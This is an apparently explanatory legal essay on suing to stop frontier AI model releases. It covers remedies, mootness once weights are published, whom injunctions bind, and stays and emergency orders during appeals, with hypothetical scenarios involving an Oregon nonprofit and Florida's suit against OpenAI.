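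A judge can sometimes make a defendant give up its profits, which removes part of the incentive to release a model before a court can rule. Profits from open weights are hard to trace because the developer gives the file away and may earn its money from cloud computing, paid support or a better reputation. Alibaba distributes Qwen through its own cloud business and has said it intends to charge the heaviest users, iXBT reports, so it at least has revenue that an accountant could examine. California law adds an obstacle for the nonprofits. The state's Supreme Court held in 2003 that a private plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law can recover money the defendant took from it, but not the defendant's profits more generally. The attorney general can ask for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but the parties would argue about whether a release was one violation or millions.

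In trade secret law, if a thief gained a head start on its competitors, a judge can bar it from using the information for about as long as honest development would have taken, even if the information is now public. By analogy, a plaintiff might ask a court to bar a developer, for some months, from selling services based on an unlawfully released model. That would remove a commercial advantage, although the file would remain public. The idea is untested, and it fits a lawsuit by a competitor better than one by a group that fears misuse.

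### Whom the order binds

Under Rule 65, an order binds outsiders only if they knowingly help the developer disobey it. If an engineer at the company sends the file to a friend to upload, and the friend knows about the order, both may be in contempt. Someone who downloaded the weights before the order and later shares them for her own reasons is acting independently, even if she has learned about the order.

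In *Alemite Manufacturing v. Staff* (1930), Judge Learned Hand explained that a court decides the rights of the people before it and cannot command the whole world. A court had forbidden a man's employer to infringe a patent, and the man later set up his own business and infringed the same patent. Hand held that he was not in contempt, so the patent owner had to sue him separately. Separate lawsuits are impractical when several thousand strangers have copies of a model.

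Websites that host the file are easier to find, but they are not automatically bound either. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family won an order requiring two people to remove defamatory posts from a consumer complaints website. They never did, and the site refused to remove the posts itself. The Seventh Circuit held that the site was not helping them disobey the order, since it had done nothing after the order except leave the posts up. On that reasoning, Hugging Face could leave a model up without being in contempt of an order against the model's developer.

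A plaintiff could sue the host, which would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That law protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court relied on it to overturn an order requiring the review site Yelp to remove reviews that a court had found defamatory. No one knows whether a judge would treat a file of weights the same way as a review. Section 230 does not protect a host from intellectual property claims, which is another reason a copyright owner can get files removed more easily than a state can. A large platform may remove the files voluntarily once a judge has found that a model is dangerous, though a platform strongly committed to open models may not.

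Copies held abroad are even harder to remove. An American judge with authority over a developer can order it to delete files it controls in any country, but needs a separate basis for authority over a foreign host or user. To enforce an American injunction abroad, a plaintiff would usually have to go to a court there, which may require a new case under its own law. Courts are generally more willing to enforce another country's judgment for a fixed sum of money than its injunctions. A host with American offices or customers has more to lose by refusing to comply, so a plaintiff would do better to start with such hosts.

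### Ordering a company to delete a model

Regulators have made companies destroy models. The best-known case is the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the company behind the photo-storage app Ever. The commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the facial data it had taken from users without their consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

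The aim was to stop Everalbum from continuing to benefit from data it should not have used. Deleting only the photos would have left the company with a model that had already learned from them. The commission used the same remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data from a weight-loss app. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition images and any models built from them, and to tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. The settlement did not make those companies defendants.

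All these companies agreed to the terms, so the cases do not show how readily a judge would order deletion if a developer resisted. The cases also concerned data that a company had obtained or used improperly, so a court would need a different justification for ordering the deletion of a dangerous model that was trained lawfully. Judges might accept one if keeping the file at all created a serious risk of theft, but they would probably ask first whether better security would be enough.

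Copyright law gives judges a more direct power to order the destruction of infringing copies, and of the articles used to make them, after a final judgment. They can also have the material impounded while the case is pending. Newspapers and authors have sued AI developers for training models on their work, and the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models in its 2023 complaint. To get such an order, a plaintiff would have to prove that the training was unlawful and that the model itself contains infringing copies or is used to make them. Settlements can be narrower. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not its models.

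Deletion works well when one company holds every copy. The company can search its servers and backups, swear that it has destroyed the weights and let an inspector check. If a hosted model has never leaked, deleting it ends its use, although any model trained on its answers would survive. The judge should let both sides' experts examine the model before it is deleted, because it may be the most important evidence in the case. The judge could also order a sealed copy kept until the appeals are over.

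After an open-weight release, the same order affects only the developer's copy. Thousands of other people could keep running the model, but the developer, which knows it best, could no longer use its copy to study an attack or test a defence. A judge who wants to reduce the danger would usually do better to let the developer keep the weights under conditions and require it to help people trying to protect themselves.

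## Is the case over once the model is out?

A developer that launches or publishes a model during a lawsuit will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot. A case becomes moot when the plaintiff loses the personal stake that standing required at the start. A federal court must dismiss the case once no order would help the plaintiff, but almost any order that would help is enough to keep it going.

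### Any useful order keeps the case alive

In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted two tapes of conversations between Church officials and their lawyers. A judge ordered the court clerk who held the tapes to hand them over. The Church appealed but failed to get the order suspended, so the IRS received copies while the appeal was pending. The appeals court then dismissed the appeal as moot. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the appeal was not moot because a court could still provide a partial remedy by ordering the IRS to return or destroy its copies, even though agents had already heard the tapes.

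The Church also wanted an order forbidding the IRS to use what it had learned. The Court noted that such an order might be an impermissible advisory opinion, because nobody knew whether the agents would use the information.

*Chafin v. Chafin* (2013) applied the same rule to a case about a child taken abroad. A federal judge in Alabama allowed a British mother to take her daughter to Scotland, and they left within hours. The Supreme Court held that the American father's appeal was not moot, even though a Scottish court might ignore an American order to return the girl. A case is moot only when a court cannot give the winner any effective relief. The mother was still a party, so an American judge could threaten her with sanctions, and the father could also contest an order to pay her more than $94,000 in costs.

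A plaintiff suing over published weights can cite both cases. A judge can order the developer to delete its own uploads, and the lawsuit isn't moot just because foreign hosts might keep their copies.

The developer also has a good precedent in *ProtectMarriage.com v. Bowen* (2014), where campaigners for California's ban on same-sex marriage wanted the state to remove its published records of their donors. The Ninth Circuit held that this claim was moot because the names had been on the internet for years and no order could make them secret again. The plaintiff in a weights case should answer that it wants to slow the model's spread, not to restore secrecy. A court could accept that argument in the first week after release and still find the claim moot by the time of the appeal.

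### Claims for money

Judges consider mootness separately for each remedy, so a claim for damages, even tiny ones, can survive when a claim for an injunction does not. In the Supreme Court's *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a public college in Georgia had stopped a student from talking about his faith, even though he had a permit to use a campus free speech area. He and another student sued, and the college dropped the policy. Everyone agreed that this ended the claim for an injunction. But the students had also asked for nominal damages, a token sum that is often $1, and the Court held 8–1 that such a claim is enough to keep a case alive if the defendant has already violated the plaintiff's rights.

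The ruling will help few of the people who fear an AI catastrophe. A plaintiff still needs standing and a legal claim that allows damages. California's Unfair Competition Law does not allow them, and negligence claims require actual harm. The second student in the Georgia case had kept quiet because of what happened to the first, and the Court did not decide whether he had suffered a completed injury. A person who fears a model but has not been hurt by it is in an even weaker position. A company whose systems AI agents have broken into can claim its actual losses, so it does not need nominal damages.

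A plaintiff should also request nominal damages in the original complaint, because in 1997 the Supreme Court refused to let a plaintiff avoid mootness by requesting them late.

If the claim survives, the plaintiff might get a ruling that the release was unlawful, which could matter far more than the dollar. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that a defendant should be able to end such a case by paying the dollar. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, agreed that a defendant could end the case by accepting a judgment for that amount. *Federal Courts Leading Case*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment, treats this power as one of the important issues the decision raises. If courts allow it, a developer could pay $1 to avoid a ruling on its release.

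Government plaintiffs can also seek civil penalties, which punish past violations, so a completed release does not end that claim. A court may also be able to make the defendant repay unlawful gains, as in the Supreme Court's *Porter v. Warner Holding Co.* (1946), where federal officials sought the return of rent that a landlord had collected above the legal limit.

### Undoing what the defendant has done

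*Porter v. Lee* (1946), a Supreme Court case, began when the federal official in charge of wartime price controls sued to stop a Kentucky landlord from evicting the Beever family. The official alleged that the landlord had refused the family's rent because he did not want children in the building. The trial judge dismissed the suit, and the appeals court refused an injunction pending appeal. The Beevers had to leave, and the appeals court then declared the case moot.

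The Supreme Court reversed. If a defendant knows that someone has sued to stop an act and completes it anyway, a judge can order the defendant to put things back as they were. The official had also asked the court to protect "any other tenant" of the same landlord, so one completed eviction did not settle whether the landlord could evict others.

A court can use this power even if no injunction was in force when the defendant acted. A court's permission may not protect the defendant either. One railway moved its repair shops after a judge freed it from a state commission's order against the move. In 1929 the Supreme Court held that the railway had taken the risk of having to restore them if the judge turned out to be wrong.

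Putting things back is harder after large construction projects. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that a dispute was not moot even though a company had laid a railway across the land in question. The line was incomplete, and no trains had run on it. Later environmental cases over finished work have gone both ways:

| Case | What had already happened | Moot? | What a judge could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
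| *Columbia Basin Land Protection Association v. Schlesinger* (1981) | A federal agency had built a power line across farmland | No | Order the towers removed |
| *Airport Neighbors Alliance v. United States* (1996) | Albuquerque had finished its runway | No | Close the runway or restrict its use |
| *Neighbors of Cuddy Mountain v. Alexander* (2002) | Loggers had cut the trees | No | Require steps to protect wildlife in the rest of the forest |
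| *Headwaters v. Bureau of Land Management* (1989) | Loggers had cut the trees | Yes | Nothing that would help |
| *Bayou Liberty Association v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2000) | A developer had built a shopping complex | Yes | Nothing the plaintiffs had asked for |
| *Feldman v. Bomar* (2008) | Hunters had killed every feral pig on a California island | Yes | Nothing |

In the power line case, the Ninth Circuit worried that if finishing a project made a case moot, an agency could ignore the law, build before the case reached a judge, and then have it dismissed. The same worry applies to a developer that rushes a release. The pig case was still moot, because the pigs were already dead and no court order could undo that.

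A judge can order a hosted model shut down, much as a judge could close the runway. Nobody can reverse the release of published weights, as with the logged forests, but the case may continue if the plaintiff has asked for something that would reduce the remaining danger. A complaint that asks only for an order against publication could fail, as the one over the shopping complex did. A careful plaintiff would also ask the judge to order the developer to remove its uploads, warn users, and limit later releases.

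### Stopping voluntarily

A defendant can also try to end a case by agreeing to stop. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the operator of a waste incinerator in South Carolina had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. The company later complied with the limit and eventually closed the plant. The Supreme Court held that these changes would make the case moot only if the violations could not reasonably be expected to happen again. That was uncertain because the company still had its discharge permit. The Court also held that the environmental groups could seek civil penalties, even though the money would go to the government, because penalties discourage further violations.

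The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that the government had put him on its No Fly List partly because of his religion, and that agents had offered to help remove him if he informed on members of his mosque. The government took him off the list after he sued, and an official later declared that he would not be put back on it "based on the currently available information". The Court unanimously held that this did not end the case, because the government might put him back for doing the same things again. The nearly eight years he had spent off the list did not end it either. The Court said private defendants have the same "formidable burden".

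Defendants can meet that burden without admitting wrongdoing. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike irrevocably promised not to sue Already, a smaller company, over its existing shoes or similar designs. Already had no plans for a shoe outside the promise, so the case was moot. An AI developer would likewise have a stronger argument for mootness with a binding promise that covers altered versions of the model than with a press release about safety.

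Legion dropped its suit over Fable 5 in July 2026, days after news that the government had withdrawn its order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no judge had to decide whether the withdrawal ended the case. If Legion had continued, the government would have had to show that it was unlikely to issue a similar order again.

### Does the next model count as the same dispute?

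A federal court can still decide a case after the dispute has ended if the challenged action ends too quickly for the courts to review it fully and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. Lawyers call this the exception for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review".

In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a veteran-owned company complained that the Department of Veterans Affairs had given work to another firm without first checking whether veteran-owned businesses could do it. The work was finished by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The Court held that two years was too short for full review, and thought Kingdomware would probably face the same problem again because it had won many government contracts and was likely to compete for more.

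AI release cycles are much shorter than two years. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in consecutive months. But a release is permanent, so only the opportunity to stop it is brief, and the developer decides how long that lasts. In the case about campaign donors, the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to disputes that are short by nature. A developer could argue that a dispute over a release is not, because nothing forced it to publish so quickly. The plaintiff would answer that the developer should not benefit from a deadline it set for itself. The plaintiff's argument seems stronger, but it is untested for AI.

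The plaintiff must also have tried to stop the release. In *Headwaters*, the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the exception because the environmental group could have preserved its case by promptly asking for a stay. A plaintiff suing over weights should therefore ask for an emergency order at each stage, even if it expects to lose.

Whether the next model raises the same dispute depends a lot on how the plaintiff describes the dispute. In *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), an anti-abortion group challenged a law that had kept it from broadcasting certain advertisements before the 2004 election. The Supreme Court did not require the group's future advertisements to match the old ones in every legally relevant detail. By the same reasoning, a dispute over whether a developer may publish weights without independent testing could recur with every model. A dispute over whether a particular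 model can help someone make a virus is much less likely to recur, because the next model will have different abilities and safeguards. The plaintiff would do better to challenge the developer's release policy and ask for an order that covers later models, just as the price official asked for one that covered later tenants.

Federal courts generally require that the same plaintiff be likely to face the problem again. This may be easier to show with published weights, since each release is open to everyone. If a state or nonprofit has standing to challenge one release, it will often be able to challenge the next. A person harmed by one model would have to show that another release is likely to harm her too. In a class action, the case can sometimes continue for the other members after the named plaintiff's claim ends, if a judge has already certified the class. A release by a different company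 would usually be a separate dispute.

If the exception applies, the court can still issue a ruling that could help the plaintiff stop the next model's release, but that does nothing about the model that is already public.

### Three endings to the Oregon suit

Suppose the Oregon nonprofit's case stays in federal court, and the nonprofit has standing and a plausible nuisance claim. The preliminary injunction hearing is set for 10 a.m. on day 18, and the developer could do any of three things before then.

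**The developer launches a hosted model on day 15.** The main claim survives, because the judge can order the developer to switch the model off. That order would be nearly as effective as one made before the launch, although it cannot reverse anything users did in those three days. The developer's better argument is that customers would lose a service they have started to rely on. The judge should give that hardship little weight, since the developer signed them up knowing about the hearing. The nonprofit can also claim damages if the model has already harmed it, for example by breaking into its computers.

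If the developer publishes the weights at 9 a.m. on day 18, the claim for an order against publication becomes moot. The request for an order to take down the developer's upload survives, and such an order would be most effective that morning. If the model spread as fast as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, an order at noon might come after several thousand downloads but before many people knew where to find other copies. After a year of appeals, the same order could have almost no effect. The developer is not in contempt, because no order was in force when it published. Under *Porter v. Lee*, the judge can still order it to undo the release, but only to the extent that it controls the copies.

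A claim about the next release also survives if the nonprofit can show that another release is likely, and it may be the most valuable claim left. The developer's decision to publish an hour before the hearing is good evidence that it will not wait next time, and the nonprofit could cite it in asking for a restraining order as soon as it learns of another planned release. Damages are less promising, because the nonprofit would need to show a loss of its own that it can trace to the model.

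**The developer announces a pause on day 12 and asks the judge to dismiss the case.** If it promises only to wait until it considers the model safe, the claim for an injunction survives, because the developer still plans to release it. OpenAI's training pause has the same weakness, because the company decides when to end it. The pause was OpenAI's second in less than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

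A plaintiff can keep the case alive and still be refused an injunction. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the government objected to a man sitting on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned after it sued. The Supreme Court held that the case was not moot but upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction. The government needed to show a real danger of another violation, which is more than the possibility that had kept the case alive. The nonprofit has the same problem if the developer has no new release date. It could still use its claim in negotiations by offering to drop the suit in return for a court order requiring, say, 30 days' notice of any release.

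### Moot questions in state court

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule. California's courts usually dismiss moot cases too, but they can choose to decide a question of broad public interest that is likely to come up again, even if the same plaintiff is unlikely to face it.

The California Supreme Court decided a moot case in *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001). Robert Wendland was conscious but had severe brain damage. His wife wanted permission to remove his feeding tube, and his mother objected. He died before the court ruled, so no decision could affect his treatment. The court decided the case anyway because the question was important and patients in this position often die before an appeal ends. Florida's courts can also decide a moot case if the question is of great public importance or likely to recur.

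Whether publishing weights can be a public nuisance seems like a good question for a court to decide even after the model is out. A disagreement about one model's test results is poorly suited to this, because other developers would learn little from the answer. Judges also choose whether to decide such a question, so a plaintiff cannot count on a ruling.

A ruling of this kind may clarify the law without stopping anyone. California judges use injunctions to prevent future conduct, not to punish past conduct, so to get one, the nonprofits in San Francisco would still have to show that another unlawful act was likely. The ruling would bind judges in other cases only if it came from an appeals court.

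In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff may recover lawyers' fees without a judgment if a suit with merit caused the defendant to change its behaviour and the plaintiff made a reasonable attempt to settle before suing. If the five developers paused because of the nonprofits' suit, the nonprofits could ask them to pay those fees even after the case was over. They would have to prove that the suit caused the pause, which could be difficult when Florida and the developers' own executives were also calling for restraint.

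### What happens to the earlier ruling

An appeal can become moot after a trial judge has decided the case, which leaves a ruling that no higher court has reviewed. In *United States v. Munsingwear* (1950), the government had accused a clothing company of charging more than the legal maximum. It lost its claim for an injunction and appealed, but then lifted the price controls on the goods, and the appeals court dismissed the appeal as moot. The government had not asked the court to vacate (cancel) the trial ruling, so the Supreme Court held that the ruling also defeated the government's claims for damages. The Court said that a ruling is usually vacated when mootness prevents an appeal, but that the losing side must ask for this.

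A losing party that makes a case moot usually cannot get the ruling against it vacated. The Supreme Court explained this in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994), where the parties had settled. Suppose a federal judge holds that nuisance law does not cover model weights, and the developer publishes the weights while the nonprofit appeals. If the appeal becomes moot, the nonprofit has a strong argument for vacating the ruling, because the developer prevented review. If the judge instead blocks the release and the developer abandons the model during its appeal, the ruling would probably stand.

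Vacating a trial court's decision matters mainly between the same parties, because other federal judges do not have to follow it. Vacatur matters more if an appeals court has already ruled and the case becomes moot before the Supreme Court can review it. In California state courts, dismissing a moot appeal leaves the judgment in force as if the appeals court had upheld it, so the appeals court can instead reverse the judgment and tell the trial judge to dismiss the case.

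### The incentive to release early

These rules give a developer little reason to rush a hosted launch, because a judge can still shut the service down. They are much less effective against a rushed open-weight release, because published weights can't be recalled. A developer that publishes before anyone sues has not had the notice that *Porter v. Lee* requires. One that publishes after the complaint but before an order avoids contempt and defeats the plaintiff's most valuable claim, though it may still face penalties, damages and a judge who no longer trusts its promises.

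A judge can weaken this incentive by asking, as soon as the case is filed, whether the developer will wait for the hearing before releasing the model. If the developer refuses and the plaintiff's evidence is strong enough, the judge has a good reason to issue a short restraining order, because a preliminary injunction may have little left to prevent by the time of the hearing.

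## What happens to the release during an appeal?

An appeal usually takes months, so the developer may be able to release the model before the appeals court rules. If the judge refused the injunction, the developer can release it immediately unless the plaintiff gets an injunction pending appeal. If the judge granted the injunction, the developer has to wait unless a court stays the order.

If the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, the weights may be permanently public before the appeals court corrects the error. If she wrongly grants it, the developer loses time and money and, if the weights count as speech, is kept from lawful speech for months. A developer that replaces its best model every month or two may find after a six-month appeal that nobody wants the disputed one. But a developer that wins the appeal still has the weights and can decide whether to publish them.

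The two mistakes are more alike for a hosted model, since a court can order the company to switch it off after the appeal.

### Stays and injunctions pending appeal

The Supreme Court set out the federal test for a stay in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, an asylum seeker from Cameroon, wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed the refusal to reopen his case. The Court told judges to consider four questions:

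- Has the applicant made a strong showing that it is likely to win the appeal?
- Will the applicant suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
- Would a stay substantially injure the other parties?
- Where does the public interest lie?

The first two questions matter most, and a mere possibility is not enough for either. Nobody has a right to a stay, even to prevent irreparable harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that a strong showing on one question cannot replace the other, so even a grave danger does not justify a stay if the legal claim is weak.

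The Court also held that deportation is not irreparable in itself, because people who win their cases can come back. It relied on the government's account of how the government helped them return, but in 2012 the government told the Court that this process had been less reliable than its brief implied. A judge should therefore be careful about relying on a developer's promise that it could withdraw a model later.

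A stay only suspends an existing order, so when a judge refuses an injunction, the plaintiff has to ask for a new order against the developer. In *The Courts of Appeals' Unlawful Injunctions*, Pleters (2026) found that federal appeals courts decide such requests with the same test that trial judges use for preliminary injunctions. These courts include the Ninth Circuit, which would hear the imaginary Oregon nonprofit's appeal.

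A side that wants a court order covering the appeal period normally asks the trial judge first, then the court of appeals, and finally the Supreme Court. It can skip the trial judge if asking there first would be impracticable. The Supreme Court is the hardest step for a plaintiff, because justices have said they will issue an injunction of this kind only if the legal right is "indisputably clear", and a right based on a new theory of public nuisance is not. The Court also considers whether a case deserves its attention. A dispute about Oregon nuisance law would probably not qualify, although a free speech question might.

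These requests can be slow even when they are treated as urgent, so a plaintiff facing a release the next day needs a faster form of relief. The docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2008) shows that Nken applied for a stay on 7 November, the government had until 17 November to respond, and the justices were due to discuss the application on 25 November.

### Administrative stays

Courts use administrative stays to freeze matters for a short time while they read the parties' filings. A court that issues one is usually not taking a view on who should win.

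Justice Barrett (2024) explained the use and risks of administrative stays in *United States v. Texas*. Texas had made it a state crime to enter Texas unlawfully from abroad, and a federal judge blocked the law in a 114-page opinion. Texas appealed and asked for a stay, and the next day the Fifth Circuit suspended the injunction in one sentence. Barrett declined to intervene because the appeals court had not yet ruled on a stay pending appeal. She wrote that an administrative stay reflects a "first-blush judgment" about which mistake would do more harm, and should last only as long as the judges need to make an intelligent decision. She warned that a court might leave one in place too long and so avoid the *Nken* test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, listed five administrative stays from the same appeals court that had lasted between 41 and 85 days.

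Even a few hours without an injunction would be too long, because a developer could upload its model weights in that time. The Supreme Court let the Texas law take effect on a Tuesday afternoon. By 10:44 that night, according to the law professor Vladeck, a different panel of the Fifth Circuit had cancelled the administrative stay, and the law was on hold again. An appeals court that needs time to think should therefore leave an injunction against publication in force. Barrett's question of which mistake would do more harm in the meantime supports the same conclusion.

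If the trial judge refused the injunction, the plaintiff needs a short-term order restraining the developer. Appeals courts often call this an administrative stay too. Pleters objects to the name, because an order barring a private party from acting is really a temporary restraining order from an appeals court.

### The power to protect an appeal

Appeals courts usually base these restraining orders on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders "in aid of" their jurisdiction, meaning their power to decide cases. The leading precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Dean Foods Co* (1966), about a merger between Dean and Bowman, two dairy companies that together had 23% of packaged milk sales in the Chicago area. Dean planned to buy Bowman's business, sell its home delivery routes and merge most of the rest into its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) thought the deal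 broke antitrust law. It asked a court of appeals to block the merger until the FTC finished its own proceedings, arguing that Bowman could not be restored as a separate company after the merger.

The appeals court temporarily barred the companies from merging, then decided on 19 January 1966 that the FTC had no authority to ask for such an order. The companies completed the merger a few hours later. On 24 January Justice Tom Clark ordered Dean not to make material changes to the business it had bought. In June the Supreme Court held that the appeals court could have blocked the merger, even though no appeal was pending yet, if an effective remedy would otherwise have been "virtually impossible".

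This reasoning applies well to model weights, but intervening five days later, as Clark did, would not work for them. Clark could still protect Bowman's plants and milk routes because Dean had not yet broken them up. Weights that spread as fast as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did in its first week would be downloaded about 300,000 times in five days.

Pleters thinks most modern injunctions pending appeal go beyond what the Act allows. In 1897 the Ninth Circuit said it could not issue injunctions, and appeals courts rarely issued them until the 1960s. In 1964 a judge in Washington allowed a hospital to give a blood transfusion to a woman who had refused it on religious grounds. He reasoned that her death would end the case, although saving her life also ended it. Since 2020 most federal appeals courts have issued injunctions pending appeal or short restraining orders, often in political disputes.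 Pleters argues that these orders protect the litigants instead of the court's jurisdiction, and that they let appeals judges ignore the deference they owe to the trial judge.

An order to keep weights private is easier to defend than most of Pleters's examples, because it decides none of the issues and the developer can publish if it wins. The developer could reply that the court would still have some power after publication, since it could order the upload deleted. The plaintiff would later make the same argument to show that the case was not moot. The plaintiff can consistently seek the order now and make that argument later, because even a slight remedy can keep a case from becoming moot, while the test in *Dean Foods* is whether an effective remedy would remain.

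### Orders to act and orders to refrain

In California's state courts, where the nonprofits have sued, a rule partly replaces these arguments. An appeal automatically suspends an order to do something, but an order not to do something normally stays in force. Justice Kruger (2021), in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors*, traced the rule back to the 1850s. If an appeal suspended every prohibition, the losing side could destroy the thing in dispute before the court ruled, leaving the other side with what an 1883 decision called "a barren victory" if it won the appeal.

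In *Daly*, a judge found that a county board broke open-meeting law when it filled a vacant seat. He ordered the board to remove the new member and seat someone chosen by the governor. Parts of the order were worded as prohibitions, such as a ban on counting the new member's votes, but the California Supreme Court treated the entire order as a command to act and held that the appeal suspended it. The court considered its own rule less than ideal, according to At the Lectern's *Order requiring removal of county supervisor is automatically stayed on appeal* (2021).

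No court has applied the rule to an AI model. The likely results are these:

| Order | Likely effect of the developer's appeal |
|---|---|
| Do not publish the weights | Order stays in force |
| Delete the upload and ask hosts to remove copies | Order suspended |
| Switch off a hosted model that customers already use | Probably suspended, but open to argument |
| Add a warning at each login | Order suspended |
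| Halt a training run in progress | Unclear |

Some cases are uncertain because judges look at what an order does as well as how it is worded. Kruger cites a 1939 decision that treated a limit on San Francisco's water storage in a reservoir as an order to act, because the limit changed the parties' positions. A developer could argue that an order to halt a service or a training run does the same. The plaintiff's best reply, which the law firm Severson draws from *Daly*, is that an order against repeating a past violation still counts as a prohibition. That reply works only if the court has found that running the service or the training was itself unlawful.

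The rule helps a plaintiff who wins before the release but hurts one who wins just after, because the developer can suspend a takedown order by appealing it the same day. California makes exceptions for orders about hazardous substances and for buildings declared a nuisance, but a computer file doesn't naturally fit either exception.

A developer under an order not to publish can still ask for a discretionary stay. California courts consider whether the appeal raises difficult legal questions and whether the benefit of winning would be "irrevocably lost" without a stay. The developer would have trouble showing the second, since it could still publish after winning. If the judge refused the injunction, the nonprofits would need a new order from the Court of Appeal to block the release during the appeal, much as they would in federal court.

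### Florida's rules

Florida's rule doesn't distinguish between orders to act and orders to refrain from acting. Under the rule, reprinted in Syfert Law's *Florida Appellate Rule 9.310*, a party that wants a stay must first ask the trial judge, who can grant or deny it and can require a bond or set other conditions. Logue (2012), in *Sunbeam Television Corp. v. Clear Channel Metroplex, Inc*, explains that the party must show it is likely to win and likely to suffer harm without a stay. An appeals court can review the judge's decision but defers heavily to it. If the Highlands County judge grants Uthmeier's motion, OpenAI will have to obey the whole order, including any login warning, until it gets a stay. In California, its appeal would probably suspend the warning automatically.

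When Florida appeals, it gets an automatic stay without having to post a bond, according to the Florida Bar. The stay would not help the state if the judge refused the injunction, because OpenAI would be as free as before. It might help if the judge granted the injunction and later cancelled it, because Florida could argue that its appeal suspended the cancellation and kept the injunction in force. The judge could lift the automatic stay, perhaps very quickly. In *State Environ Protection v. Pringle*, a trial judge lifted one without a hearing in December 1997, and by the next day the state was asking the appeals court to restore it.

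A Florida dispute shows how unpredictable the timing can be. On 16 October 2026, Uthmeier and others asked an appeals court to ban publication of a grand jury report that the court had ordered erased. The court refused the same day, according to WLRN's *Appeals court denied Hope Florida publication ban, opens second leak probe* (2026). At 11:36 that night, the Republican Party of Florida asked a judge in Highlands County, where the OpenAI case is pending, to ban broadcasts of the report's findings. The first judge withdrew, and on 20 October her replacement ruled that he would not act without hearing from the other side. In a similar dispute over model weights, a developer could have published them at any time in those four days.

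### Which status quo?

Judges often say that an order during an appeal should preserve the status quo, but Justice Barrett noted that the term has no settled definition. In the Texas case, it could have meant the situation just before the state passed its law, just before anyone sued, or when the appeal reached the court. The status quo is even harder to define for AI, because developers may release new models every month.

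The status quo could be defined by the last released model. The nonprofits asked for something close to this, a limit based on the developers' best systems of 12 November. Without an early order, that baseline soon goes out of date. Meyers Nave, the law firm that won *Daly*, says the court measured the status quo as of the trial court's judgment. A developer that launches a hosted model after the complaint but before the ruling could therefore argue that the launch is part of the status quo, and that an order to withdraw the model is an order to act.

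A developer might instead argue that preserving the status quo means letting a training run in progress continue. The plaintiff would say that the finished model does not exist yet and the court should keep it that way. Engineers can save a partly trained model and resume later, so a halt is reversible, though idle computers are expensive. While OpenAI's voluntary pause lasts, an order against training its most capable models would preserve the status quo and would burden the company only once it wanted to resume. Florida's request also covers smaller models, where OpenAI can more easily claim that an order would disrupt existing work.

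An announced launch is the weakest candidate for the status quo. Customers may have made plans around the date, but the weights are still private. If announcing a launch were enough to change the status quo, a developer would always announce one before the hearing.

The phrase is therefore of limited use to a judge in these cases. A more useful question is which mistake the court could correct after the appeal. For unpublished weights, this means keeping them private for a short time. For a hosted model that hospitals or small businesses already depend on, it may mean leaving the service running with extra safeguards.

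### Twenty hours

In the imaginary Oregon suit, the judge rules at 4 p.m. on day 21 and the developer plans to publish at noon the next day. If she refuses the injunction, the night might go like this:

| Time | Hours left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | 20 | The judge refuses the injunction. The nonprofit immediately asks her for an injunction pending appeal. |
| 5 p.m. | 19 | She refuses that too. The nonprofit files its notice of appeal and warns the Ninth Circuit that an emergency motion is coming. |
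| 9 p.m. | 15 | The nonprofit files the motion with the judge's decision, its experts' statements and the developer's announcement. |
| 10 p.m. | 14 | The court tells the developer to respond by 8 a.m. |
| 8 a.m. | 4 | The developer responds. |
| 11 a.m. | 1 | The judges issue a short restraining order, or have not yet decided. |
| Noon | 0 | The developer publishes unless an order is in force. |

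This schedule is optimistic, since it works only if the nonprofit's lawyers wrote most of the motion before they knew they had lost. The appeals judges have three hours to read both sides' papers. They can't assess the risk of a frontier model in that time, but they can see that they will lose most of their power once the release happens at noon. They could order the developer to wait a few days and set a date for deciding the motion properly.

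If the appeals court has not ruled by noon, the developer can publish the weights. An order at 5 p.m. might then come after about 12,500 downloads, based on the average hourly rate for GPT-OSS 120B in its first week.

Suppose instead that the judge grants the injunction at 4 p.m. and the developer asks for a stay that night. If the appeals judges have not decided by noon, the weights remain private. So the trial judge's ruling also determines which side benefits when the appeals court is slow.

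### Ways to buy time

A developer can agree to a notice undertaking, a formal promise to tell the plaintiff and the court some days before it publishes. It admits nothing by agreeing and can keep working on the model. Ten days' notice would have given the Oregon nonprofit 240 hours instead of 20. The judge should put the promise in an order, so that breaking it is contempt. An undertaking is most useful when the developer has not announced a release date, because the plaintiff might otherwise learn of the release only after the model is available to download.

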